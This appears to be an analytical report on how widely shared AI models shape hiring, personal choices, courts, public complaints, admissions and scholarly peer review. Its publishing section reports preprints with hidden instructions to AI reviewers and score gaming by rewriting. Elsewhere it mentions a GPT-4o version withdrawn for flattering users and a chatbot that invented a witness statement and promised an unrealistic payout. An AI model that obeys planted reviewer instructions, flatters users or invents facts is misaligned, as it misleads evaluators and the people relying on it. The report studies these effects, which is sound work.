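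*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Employers who all switch to the best models available may therefore start making more of the same mistakes without intending to.

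When 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, the errors of two models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. If n raters have errors that correlate at r, a standard formula shows that their average is as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent raters. With n = 20 and r = 0.65, the models were equivalent to only 1.5 independent raters. The true number is probably higher, because Kim and colleagues defined an error as a difference from their own hand ratings. Any mistakes in those ratings made all the models appear wrong together, which raised the measured correlation.

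They then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one ranking, 75 per cent would get none. With a mixture of 20 models, the share was around 20 per cent. The mixture helped a great deal, but the result was still far from that of independent rankings. Some of the applicants without an interview may have been poor candidates for the job.

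To find the source of the similarity, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared two versions of ten open models: the base version, which has only learned to continue text, and the version after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and answer well. For each of 760 vacancies, each model chose between two invented applicants. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest race, sex and age. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the rival more than half of the time.

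Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. If the ten models had chosen by coin flip, they would have excluded about 1 per cent. The share rose mainly because the post-trained models paid more attention to skills, degrees and previous jobs, an improvement that also made them agree more often on who was better. But they also became 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants, with eight of the ten models shifting in this direction. As a result, they excluded 20.1 per cent of older applicants and 14.5 per cent of younger ones.

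The 17.3 per cent figure is hard to apply to a real labour market. All ten models compared the same two applicants, so anyone paired with a much stronger rival lost ten times, whereas real employers have different pools of applicants. The profiles were also shorter than real résumés, and the models were small enough to run on a single chip. The age gap is more informative, because each applicant's qualifications and rival stayed the same whether they appeared old or young. If most suppliers' models have this bias, switching suppliers would not remove it.

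### Agents that choose on people's behalf

People's lives could also become more alike if they let the same model choose their films, books or restaurants. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 110,000 choices that 1,000 American Facebook users had made about which pages to follow. The data were collected between 2007 and 2012. The researchers paired up 100 pages per person and asked GPT-4o to pick one from each pair. A generic agent received no information about the user, while a personalised agent received the user's age and sex, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their status updates. For comparison, the researchers also picked one page from each pair at random.

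Both agents favoured popular pages. Choices became less distinctive by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and 0.08 with the personalised one, which are small effects. However, the personalised agent reduced the range of topics among a person's pages more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic agent. An agent that knows somebody likes country music may keep choosing it, which keeps that person's choices different from other people's but makes them less varied.

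In a second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and newer agents chose the same number of items for them. The generic agent's choices were far less distinctive than people's own, by 2.2 standard deviations, but it had no information to tell one person from another. The personalised agent, which received a summary of the person's ChatGPT history, made choices that were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than people's own, though somewhat less varied in content.

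The same kind of model can therefore make people more or less alike, depending on what information it has about them. Matz and colleagues also found that distinctiveness and variety fell further when agents picked items one at a time instead of all at once. No one in either study had to live with the agent's choices, so we don't know whether people would accept them or whether their tastes would change.

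People who use the same model to negotiate can still get different results if they have a chance to express their own differences. In an experimental market described in *Agentic Interactions*, people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them. The outcomes varied, if anything, more than when people negotiated with each other, and the differences depended on who had written the instructions.

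### Agents that follow one another

The copies of a model discussed so far worked without seeing each other's decisions. When they can see them, an option's small early lead may grow. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. It adapted the Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unknown songs and sometimes saw how often others had downloaded them.

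Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Agents had different invented backgrounds and musical tastes, but all agents in the same "world" ran on the same model. For each model, one world had 1,440 agents with no information about other agents. In another 16 worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, starting from zero. Half of these worlds also listed the most popular songs first.

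Seeing the counts changed what the agents recommended in all 13 models. When songs appeared in order of popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents in a world predicted later success better than the songs' appeal to agents that saw no counts did. Worlds running on the same model therefore ended up with different hits, even though the model gave all their agents the same tendency to follow whichever song got ahead.

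People in the Music Lab also followed the crowd, but good songs tended to recover. In 15 of its 16 worlds with visible counts, popularity matched the songs' independent appeal better in the second half than in the first. Good songs did not recover as consistently among agents. On the study's main measure, agents' recommendations moved about nine times as far from independent judgement as people's choices did when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when they were in order of popularity. These comparisons are loose because people listened to the songs and downloaded them, while agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four titles. Agents herded less when they could pick 12 titles.

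Herding also varied a great deal between models. Models that reason step by step before answering herded less than the others, and models that scored higher on a general test of ability usually did too. Under the stronger influence, GPT-5 moved about as far from independent judgement as people had. If herding continues to fall as ability rises, newer models may herd less on simple tasks like this one. Hashemi and colleagues warn that the improvement might disappear on harder tasks, or when agents can argue with and reward each other.

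Copies of a model can also erase differences as they pass text to one another. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent a news article through chains of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.0 Flash, each of which passed on the important parts. About 9 of the article's 26 details survived, and most of the loss happened within the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longer than percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt. In other chains, texts drifted towards the same moderately confident, unemotional style, whether they began as very certain or very tentative, heated or calm. Human readers found the final versions more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts. This is a problem for anyone who treats agreement between AI-written summaries as confirmation, because the summaries may all have lost the same doubts.

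### What common models and mixtures are good for

A shared model can also help some of the people it evaluates. In a second simulation by Kim and colleagues, 60 applicants competed for 30 jobs, and all the jobs were filled whichever models the firms used. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who were hired got employers they liked better on average, because the same people topped every list and could choose among several offers. This average excludes the 30 applicants who were not hired.

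A shared model also benefited people who could not spend much time on applications. When firms ranked applicants at random, someone who sent 30 applications was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who sent one. When all firms used the same model, the ratio was only about two, because further applications mostly brought the same result. A monoculture therefore removes second chances, but it also reduces the advantage of people who can apply to many firms.

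Firms did best when each used the latest model from a different company. These models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy made up for it. Diversity therefore has a downside if it means using worse models. The base models that Bone and colleagues tested locked out fewer applicants than the post-trained ones, largely because they were worse at recognising a good match, and choosing applicants by lottery would lock out even fewer.

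A shared model is also easier to repair. When OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, one decision changed the answers that hundreds of millions of people received. If a hundred employers each used a different tool, each would have to find and fix its own tool's faults. But someone has to notice a shared fault before it can be fixed, and that is harder when no other tool gives a different answer.

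The evidence that mixtures preserve variety is weaker than the theory. Kim and colleagues' interview simulation supports it for mixtures of models, which shut out about 20 per cent of applicants instead of 75 per cent. For mixtures of people and agents, the naming game gives only weak support, since the group with eight agents showed extra variety but the group with 18 did not. Hashemi and colleagues used only one model per world, so they could not test whether a few people, or a few agents running on another model, would stop a bad song from building a large lead.

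Using a mix of reviewers, whether people or models, helps an employer or public office when the reviewers make different mistakes. Two brands of model may not differ enough, as their shared wrong answers show. A human reviewer who sees the model's score first may also repeat its mistakes, since participants in the face experiments learned a classifier's bias by working alongside it. An office could check for this overlap by giving the same past cases to each reviewer separately and counting how often they wrongly reject the same person.

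## What happens when AI agents make it easier to deal with institutions?

Many people who are entitled to a benefit, a refund or a ruling never ask for it, because finding the right rule and writing a convincing letter take too long. Friction is the time, money or effort it takes to make a request or produce a document. Public services often rely on friction, sometimes without meaning to, because they have enough staff and money for the requests they usually get but not for requests from everyone who could make one. An AI agent that reads the rules and writes the letter removes some of this friction. The service then has to handle more requests or find another way to limit them.

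### From a cheaper request to a stricter rule

Suppose that complaining to the housing ombudsman takes a tenant ten hours, and that tenants value an hour of their time at £12. Tenants then complain only if they expect to gain more than £120. An AI assistant cuts the work to two hours, worth £24, so tenants who expect to gain £60 or £100 start to complain too. Caseworkers fall behind, and the ombudsman introduces a £96 fee. For tenants who use the assistant, the fee and their time now add up to £120, and their complaints fall back to the old level. For tenants without an assistant, the total is £216, so those who expect to gain £150 no longer complain, although they did before anyone had an assistant.

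Like the ombudsman's stricter form, the fee pushes more tenants to use the assistant, because for some of them complaining is now worthwhile only with its help. If all tenants use it, the ombudsman receives as many complaints as at the start, but the main burden on tenants is the fee rather than the time it takes to complain, and some can't afford the fee. Until then, tenants without an assistant suffer a spillover effect that is hard to see, because nobody records the complaints they decide not to make.

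*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains the service. The requests may be more numerous, more complex or both. Agents can make it easier to learn which rules apply, fill in forms and meet deadlines, and can make dealing with officials less stressful. Convenience raises demand even without language models. The paper cites a study of Boston, where reports to the city rose by 33 per cent after it introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

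### Evidence from 84 services

Schmitz and colleagues searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from health to freedom of information, to find out whether flooding is happening. For each country and area, a language model with web search proposed services that might be affected, 2,288 in all. Models then gathered and checked evidence on nearly all of them, and a human reviewer decided which cases to keep. A service was included only if AI could make requests easier to make in a specific way, demand had changed consistently with that, and the government or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI. Fewer than one in twenty met all three conditions, which left 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions.

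| What Schmitz and colleagues recorded | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Officials attribute the change to AI | 58 | 69% |
| Only outside sources attribute it to AI | 26 | 31% |
| More requests | 50 | 60% |
| More complex requests | 76 | 90% |
| Both more and more complex requests | 42 | 50% |
| Government responds with AI tools | 21 | 25% |
| Government responds with friction | 14 | 17% |
| Government responds with redesign | 13 | 15% |

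Courts and legal services account for the most cases (19), followed by complaints to regulators (10) and social benefits (9). In German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, some letters were more than 4,000 pages long. Most people in the dataset seem to have acted in good faith, but in Brazil some tried to obtain disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates.

In 87 per cent of cases, language models wrote legally sophisticated text cheaply. People generally submitted the text themselves, and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence yet of more autonomous behaviour, such as agents navigating government websites on their own. This may be partly because officials can't always tell when an agent has been used. A 20-page letter full of stock phrases looks like a chatbot's work, but a short online form looks the same whether a person or an agent filled it in.

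Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would require many separate bodies to have made the same mistake. But officials read the same news about AI and look for the same phrases, so those bodies may not have reached their conclusions independently. Only 25 cases include yearly figures, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released in 2022. The dataset therefore can't be used to estimate how much demand agents have caused or how common flooding is. It probably also misses many cases, because it includes only those explicitly attributed to AI.

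The strain so far is moderate. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and calls for more money, but less disruption than earlier mass campaigns of public comments caused. Reports from Britain also suggest moderate strain. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, says that Deborah Evans, who heads an association of council lawyers, estimates that a typical complaint has grown from about 2 pages to 20. Transport for London received a record number of information requests in 2025–26, but the total was only 5 per cent above its previous peak.

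Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk with requests such as court claims and tax returns, where success is worth a lot of money and the difficulty of applying used to keep people away. They base this partly on theory and earlier surges, and have not tested whether it predicts which services come under strain.

### People without lawyers in American courts

Much better figures are available for the US federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, analysed more than 4.5 million civil cases filed since the 2005 fiscal year, excluding those brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, people represented themselves in about 11 per cent of these cases. By the 2025 fiscal year (to September), the share had reached 16.8 per cent. The number of such cases had risen by 79 per cent, from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while other cases had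 grown by only about 7 per cent. A second court database gives higher shares throughout but a similar rise. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, also found that the share of plaintiffs representing themselves rose from 11.33 to 16.94 per cent. This supports Shah and Levy's figures but does not show what caused the increase.

Almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. The number of cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number in which only the defendant lacked one fell slightly. In all but six states, the 2025 total was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

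Each case also generated more work. In the 54 courts with full records, Shah and Levy counted docket entries, such as motions, responses and orders, in the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158 per cent more entries per court than before generative AI, because there were about 87 per cent more cases and 38 per cent more entries per case. Cases with lawyers had 23 per cent more entries each, perhaps because lawyers use AI too. Despite the extra work, the share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days was about the same as in 2015–2019.

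Shah and Levy then ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019–2022, then 1 per cent of those from 2023, 3.5 per cent from 2024, 10.5 per cent from 2025 and 18 per cent from early 2026. This shows that AI-written text is spreading through the courts. However, the sample includes complaints by lawyers, and too few by people without lawyers to show whether the additional plaintiffs used AI.

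Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* questions whether AI-text detectors work on legal documents. But the detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that false alarms are rare. If it misses some AI text, the true share of complaints containing AI text is higher than the measured share. The response also proposes two other causes of the surge, rising household debt and cuts at federal agencies that used to sue companies on people's behalf.

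Debt explains the data poorly in one respect, because people who fall behind on payments usually get sued rather than sue. Hardship could still leave people who have claims of their own unable to afford a lawyer. Self-represented filings rose around the recession of 2008, by 42 per cent between 2008 and 2012 according to the Georgetown response, or by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013 according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Both increases are much smaller than the recent one. The federal cuts began in 2025, when the share of self-represented cases had already reached 14.5 per cent, so they can explain only the last part of the rise.

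One of Shah and Levy's arguments for AI as the cause of the surge is weaker than it looks. They point out that the surge was concentrated in "simple" kinds of case, such as civil rights and foreclosure, and largely absent from patent and securities cases. But they defined a kind of case as simple if people had often represented themselves in it before 2022, so anything that made lawyers less affordable would probably also have had its largest effect in those kinds of case. AI still seems the most likely main cause, because it fits the timing, the rise among plaintiffs and the spread across states. Shah and Levy do not claim to have estimated its effect, since everyone gained access to chatbots at once and no comparable group lacked it.

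### A tribunal changes its rules

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, is one of the clearest examples of an institution responding. Dynamic Business reported that it received slightly more than 30,000 applications a year until about 2023, then 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25. In February 2026 its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, expected that year's workload to be more than 70 per cent higher than three years earlier, and called AI the only reasonable explanation. QLS Proctor's *FWC issues Guidance Note on AI use* (2026) reports that he later said nothing in the labour market accounted for the growth. Hatcher's explanation is inferred from the timing of the growth and the language of the applications, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a similar tribunal would be.

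Mondaq's *Rise Of AI “Slop” Fair Work Claims* describes how Hatcher also tried giving ChatGPT a few facts about an imaginary dismissal. In less than ten minutes, the chatbot produced an application that was ready to file and a witness statement that was largely invented. It also suggested that compensation of 15,000 to 40,000 Australian dollars was realistic, although the facts gave the case no reasonable prospect of success. But iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports that Hatcher considered it a win for access to justice that dismissed employees can now learn within minutes that the Commission exists and that they have 21 days to apply.

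The Commission published draft rules on AI in March. In June the government introduced a bill that would let the Commission decide some matters on written submissions alone, if both sides agree. The bill would also require some people whose claims the Commission had dismissed as hopeless or vexatious to get permission before filing similar ones. In July, Hatcher amended the Commission's rules to allow for AI tools in its own work, according to a timeline in Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *AI-assisted Fair Work Commission Claims* (2026).

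Since 20 October, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Fair Work Commission has had to disclose how they used it and check the document's facts and citations. Witness statements must be based on the witness's own knowledge and words. If people ignore these rules, the Commission can disregard the document, order them to pay costs or dismiss the case, according to Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission Releases New AI Guidance And Warns Against Blind Reliance*.

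Unlike a fee, most of these duties apply only to people who use AI, and someone who hides their use avoids the work of disclosure. Other changes affect everyone. The Commission has indicated that it will hold shorter conciliation meetings, and it now rejects some late applications without first asking the employer for a response, according to Mondaq's *New Legislation To Address AI And The Fair Work Commission's Caseload Challenge*. The disclosure rules are too recent to show how applicants and their chatbots will adapt, so nobody has yet observed the full cycle.

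Some British ombudsmen have begun to limit the length of complaints or the size of attachments, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. An agent can shorten a complicated complaint to fit a word limit in seconds, while a person writing alone may need an hour.

### Who makes the extra requests?

A surge of complaints that looks like a burden to an office may come from people using their rights. In *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*, Thomas describes how Newport City Council in Wales reported a 90 per cent rise in complaints it judged to be both valid and AI-assisted, and a 77 per cent rise in invalid AI-assisted complaints. These percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying numbers, and some residents may have used AI to write complaints they would have made anyway. Still, the figures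 suggest that valid complaints grew too.

England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman upheld 83 per cent of the 4,441 complaints it investigated in detail in 2024–25, according to *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*. Those were only a fifth of the complaints and enquiries it dealt with, so the figure doesn't show that most complaints had merit. Even so, deterring complaints at random would also keep out many people whom a council has treated wrongly. The number of complaints rose by a third the following year, and nobody has established how much of that rise was due to AI.

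A case from Vermont shows how useful drafting with AI can be. Before 2022, people without lawyers brought about 45 federal cases a year in Vermont. In the 2024 fiscal year they brought 1,121, nearly all from immigrants asking the court to order the US immigration agency to decide long-delayed applications. A guide on Reddit recommended drafting the claim with Microsoft Copilot, paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it, and filing it in Vermont, where the court was thought to be fast. Shah and Levy regard these as legitimate individual claims, but together they increased the small court's self-represented cases 25-fold.

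At the other extreme, Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten lawsuit a court dismissed within a month. He then used ChatGPT and Claude to submit a typed complaint and 50 other filings. The court dismissed that case too, but staff first had to read and record every document. The judge then ordered that anything else the man sent be shredded.

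In national figures, weak cases like this one do not appear to dominate the increase. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, the share dismissed by judges rose from 60 to 63 per cent, the share settled rose from 20 to 23 per cent, and the share clearly lost fell from 19 to 13 per cent. Clear wins stayed below 1 per cent. Settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, so the courts handled roughly two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement.

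Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the settlements were worth to people who would otherwise have received nothing, and Shah and Levy have no data on this. A settlement is also an imperfect sign that a claim had merit, because a defendant may pay to avoid legal costs. One British employer in the Guardian report expected to spend about £30,000 before a tribunal hearing over a dismissal the employer considered fair.

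### Friction or added capacity

An institution under strain can discourage requests or increase its capacity to handle them. The table compares the main options. It draws on the assessment by Schmitz and colleagues and adds some likely effects on access.

| Response | Speed | Effect on the surge | Who may lose access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast where a payment system exists | Fewer requests, but no simpler ones | People with little money |
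| Caps on number or length | Fast | Fewer repeat requests, or less to read in each | People with several problems or a complicated one |
| Identity checks | Fast only where a digital identity system exists | Less filing under false names, and caps that are easier to enforce | People without documents or digital skills |
| Redesign | Fast for small changes, but years for large ones | Less work per request | People whose situation doesn't fit the form |
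| AI processing | Fast for tools that handle one step, slow for whole decisions | Possibly far more capacity | People whose valid request the system misreads |

Schmitz and colleagues judge from earlier surges that friction will usually be enough to prevent an operational breakdown, but they did not measure whether any of the responses in their dataset worked. The type of friction matters. If an office asks for more detail or more documents, an agent can often supply them with little effort, so the requirement mainly deters people who have no agent. Fees and in-person appointments remain effective because agents cannot yet get around them, but these requirements burden people who are poor, disabled or far from an office. Some governments have chosen narrower measures. A Dutch reform stopped companies from collecting fees on certain kinds of objection to property valuations, but still let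 people object for themselves.

A refundable fee could deter weak claims more precisely. If the housing ombudsman returned its £96 fee whenever it upheld a complaint, a tenant with an 80 per cent chance of success would expect to lose about £19, while one with a 10 per cent chance would expect to lose about £86. But the tenant would still need £96 upfront and have to judge the odds correctly. A chatbot that promises thousands of dollars for a hopeless claim, as ChatGPT did in Hatcher's test, would weaken the deterrent.

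Adding capacity excludes fewer people, but someone has to pay for it and it may attract further demand. Haines reports in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* that the public services ombudsman for Wales asked for a 5.4 per cent budget increase, including 2.4 points for rising demand, after its staff had begun to queue new cases. Faster answers also give people more reason to make requests. If adding capacity for 100 requests drew in 30 more, the loop gain would be 0.3, and an office with a shortfall of 100 would need to add capacity for about 143 to catch up. US federal courts can hardly add capacity, because only Congress can create new judgeships and interim guidance bars judges from drafting opinions with AI.

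Most institutions have so far used AI only for small parts of their work. APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission* reports that the commission uses it to sort workplace agreements for staff and rules out generative AI for decisions under its main legislation. Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman launches new AI assistant for complainants* reports that the English local government ombudsman launched an assistant in January 2026 that tells people how to complain and what the ombudsman can investigate. Such an assistant might reduce misdirected complaints. In Wales, the ombudsman's legal director had described people who complained before contacting the body responsible, and AI tools that misstated the office's powers. An assistant might also encourage more people to complain.

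Large redesigns and new computer systems take years, whereas an office can introduce a fee or close an online form during a surge. Schmitz and colleagues therefore think that governments may resort to adding friction even where added capacity would serve the public better. But an institution can sometimes remove the reason for a request. The Vermont plaintiffs wanted only a decision on their applications, and would have had no reason to sue if the immigration agency had decided on time. A higher court fee would have kept some of them out of court and left them waiting.

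## What happens when applicants and evaluators both use AI?

The effort of writing a complaint mainly limits how many complaints an ombudsman receives. In hiring, university admissions and scholarly publishing, evaluators also learn something about applicants from their effort. A cover letter that responds to the details of a job advertisement shows that the applicant read it closely and wanted the job enough to write the letter. If AI can write such letters in seconds, employers will receive more of them but won't learn as much about the applicants.

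### Why a letter can carry information

Economists call this costly signalling, following a theory that Michael Spence published in 1973. A signal separates strong candidates from weak ones if it is so much harder for the weak ones to produce that imitating the strong ones isn't worth it. The signal doesn't need to be useful in itself.

Suppose 100 people, 20 of them strong applicants, apply for 20 short contracts worth £100 each. Writing a tailored letter takes a strong applicant time and effort worth £20. It takes a weak applicant £120 worth, because they struggle to work out what the job involves. Employers give contracts first to people who sent tailored letters. All 20 strong applicants write one and get a contract, for a gain of £80 each. A weak applicant who also wrote one would have a 20 in 21 chance of a contract, worth about £95, which is less than the £120 of effort. Only strong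 applicants therefore write tailored letters, so employers can use the letters to identify them.

Now an AI assistant writes an equally good letter for £1. The first weak applicant to use it pays £1 for a chance worth £95. Once all 100 applicants send tailored letters, employers can only choose at random, and on average they hire 4 strong applicants and 16 weak ones. A strong applicant's expected gain falls from £80 to £19. But nobody has a reason to stop, because employers consider anyone without a tailored letter last, and that applicant would lose the expected £19.

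Applicants as a group gain slightly because their letters now cost £100 in total instead of £400, but strong applicants and employers are worse off.

### Cover letters on a freelance platform

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect in 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short contracts. They used a language model to grade how closely each application responded to the job post. Before ChatGPT, a grade one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. By 2024, the equivalent reduction was $15. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer to prepare tended to get lower grades. Meanwhile, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

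Galdin and Silbert estimated who gains and who loses by modelling the market with data from before ChatGPT, then simulating it without written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Part of the reason is that more able workers tended to ask for more money, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers can compare only bids and work histories.

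These percentages come from a simulation of the worst case, in which applications carry no information. Real employers still gave applications some weight. The simulation also leaves out any help that AI gives people with the work itself. In the actual data, the job completion rate was only about 1 per cent lower after ChatGPT's release than before. Employers may have hired weaker programmers who then finished the job with AI, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

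In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied more than 5 million letters from the same site to see what changed after April 2023, when the site gave some paying members a button that writes a tailored letter. Using the tool made letters 1.3 standard deviations more tailored, and access helped people who had previously written generic letters the most. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, which suggests a spillover effect on people who still wrote their own.

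The evidence that the tool improved letters is stronger than the evidence that it caused the 52 per cent fall. Cui and colleagues could compare letters from members with and without access to the tool. But they had no unaffected employers to compare, because every employer received letters from both groups and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month earlier. They found no change in the total number of interviews, hires or completed jobs. Neither study observed whether more able workers lost contracts.

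### Admissions essays

Some evaluators ban AI to try to keep applications informative about the applicants. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays and, from 2023, had to sign a statement that they had not used generative AI.

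The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector, and counted only those it classified with high confidence as mainly AI-written. It flagged almost none from the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, so false alarms seem to be rare. In 2025, 56 per cent of applicants submitted at least one flagged essay, including 69 per cent of international applicants and 39 per cent of domestic ones. The true figures are probably higher, because a detector tuned to avoid false alarms misses some AI text.

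Essays improved after ChatGPT arrived, mostly in grammar, style and clarity. But in 2023 and 2024, an applicant's chance of admission was 7.7 percentage points lower for each AI-written essay. The difference fell to 1.5 points after the researchers adjusted for about 400 details of the applications, such as grades, test scores and references. The typical AI user submitted 2.3 such essays, for a total difference of about 3.5 points. Adjusting for essay quality as well raised the difference to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the typical AI user.

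This evidence doesn't establish that using AI caused the penalty. Most of the raw gap disappeared after adjusting for other differences between applicants, and a modest difference that the data missed could explain the rest. The larger estimate also relies on a language model's grades of essay quality. If those grades are too high for AI-written prose, some of the apparent penalty for using AI is really a penalty for weaker essays.

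A separate test makes a real penalty more plausible. Five admissions officers each rated up to 100 essays, half of them AI-written, for how likely they were to be AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, they would have suspected the AI-written one more about 70 per cent of the time. The more they suspected AI, the lower they rated an essay's quality, even after adjustment for its measured quality and whether GPTZero had flagged it. Their suspicions were often wrong, and GPTZero classified as human-written about a third of the essays they suspected. Applicants who obeyed the rule may therefore get lower ratings because other people use AI.

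The programme overhauled its admissions process for the 2025 cycle after seeing these results. Isley and colleagues left that year's decisions out of their analysis because their findings might have influenced those decisions.

### The arms race in scholarly publishing

In publishing, the evaluators use AI too. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on 230 publications and official records to trace how each side responds to the other. AI makes papers easier to write, so submissions rise, and reviewers and conferences turn to AI to cope. Authors then learn what AI reviewers score highly, and organisers respond with new rules. The table shows what researchers and organisers have recorded at the first three steps. ICLR and AAAI are large AI conferences, and the figure for ICLR 2026 is an estimate cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026).

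| Step | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More submissions | 42% more at the journal Organization Science after ChatGPT | Journal records |
| More submissions | Annual growth at ICLR up from 25% to 59% | Conference records |
| AI in reviewing | At least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews AI-assisted | Inferred from the text |
| AI in reviewing | 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews fully AI-generated | Estimate |
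| AI in reviewing | An official AI review for all 22,977 papers in full review at AAAI-26 | Conference records |
| Authors adapt | 18 preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers | Audit of public manuscripts |
| Authors adapt | Scores up by 1.21 points out of 10 after rewriting, with the same evidence | Experiment with AI reviewers |

At Organization Science, much of the growth came from manuscripts that a detector scored as heavily AI-assisted, so AI is a likely cause. Estimates of how much AI raises each researcher's output are less reliable. One study of 2.1 million preprints found increases of 36 to 60 per cent after authors adopted AI, but it treated an author's first paper with signs of AI text as the start of adoption. Authors who are already writing more papers have more chances to be flagged, and Renault and colleagues found similar increases in simulations where AI had no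 effect on output.

AI reviews differ in how much authority they have. At AAAI-26, for example, the official AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, and human reviewers still assessed every paper. In a study of 82 papers, GPT-5.2 scored 60 per cent on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, while the top-rated human review scored 48 per cent. But AI reviews overlapped much more with one another than human reviews did, so a second AI review adds less than a second human one.

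Authors can also practise on an AI reviewer that anyone can query, changing a draft's framing and resubmitting it until the score rises. In the rewriting experiment, this succeeded 75 per cent of the time, even though the methods, data and figures stayed the same. Changes to the discussion and the account of earlier work were especially effective, and some criticisms disappeared although the weaknesses remained. Clearer writing may deserve a slightly better score, so the gain may not all have been manipulation. There is little evidence so far that such rewriting has changed the decisions of real conferences.

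Organisers have also used hidden instructions. In 2026 ICML, another AI conference, placed hidden watermarks in manuscripts to identify reviews written by language models. After checking the results by hand, it punished reviewers who had used the models after agreeing not to. Ordinary detectors are less dependable. When the conference NeurIPS checked 969 position papers in 2026, a detector gave 28 per cent of them its maximum AI score when it analysed whole documents, but only 13 per cent scored high when it analysed passages of 100 words.

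Much less is known about what happens after a new rule. Wang and colleagues found that studies rarely follow a single conference through the whole sequence of a new safeguard, the ways people evade it and the organisers' next response. AI-assisted writing has grown about as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without, but this comparison cannot show what any one policy achieved. Without longer studies, nobody can tell whether each cycle is larger or smaller than the last.

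*Tenure Under Pressure* (Jiang, 2025) simulates 30,000 business scholars submitting papers to 100 journals over six years. In the simulation, the first scholars to use AI benefited, but acceptance rates fell sharply as submissions grew, and those still working towards a permanent post suffered most. The fall in acceptance rates largely follows from the assumption that journals cannot publish more papers, so if submissions double, the acceptance rate halves.

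### Why a cap can make each submission longer

A simple remedy is to limit how many papers each person can submit. In 2026, the preprint website arXiv introduced a limit of two a month. But a limit controls only the number of submissions, and reviewers' total work also depends on how long each one takes to review.

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a year and each takes 5 hours to review, or 5,000 hours in total. If a cap on submissions cuts the number to 600 and the papers stay the same, reviewing them takes 3,000 hours. But authors who can submit fewer papers have a reason to put more into each, and if each then takes 9 hours to review, the total rises to 5,400. The work of writing used to limit how much authors added, but with AI, writing up an extra experiment or adding 40 references takes little effort. A page limit may not help either, because AI can compress the same material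 into fewer pages that each take longer to read.

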